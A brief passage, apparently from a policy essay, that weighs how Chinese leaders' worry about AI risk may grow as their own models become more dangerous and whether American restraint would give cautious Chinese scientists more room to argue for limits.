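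On this account, Chinese leaders will worry more about AI as their own models become more dangerous, whether or not the United States is friendly. Keeping China behind would delay the danger from Chinese models, but also the experience that might make Chinese leaders cautious. American restraint would probably give Chinese scientists who worry about AI more room to argue for limits, but they would still have to persuade a government that has so far accepted their warnings without slowing its labs.
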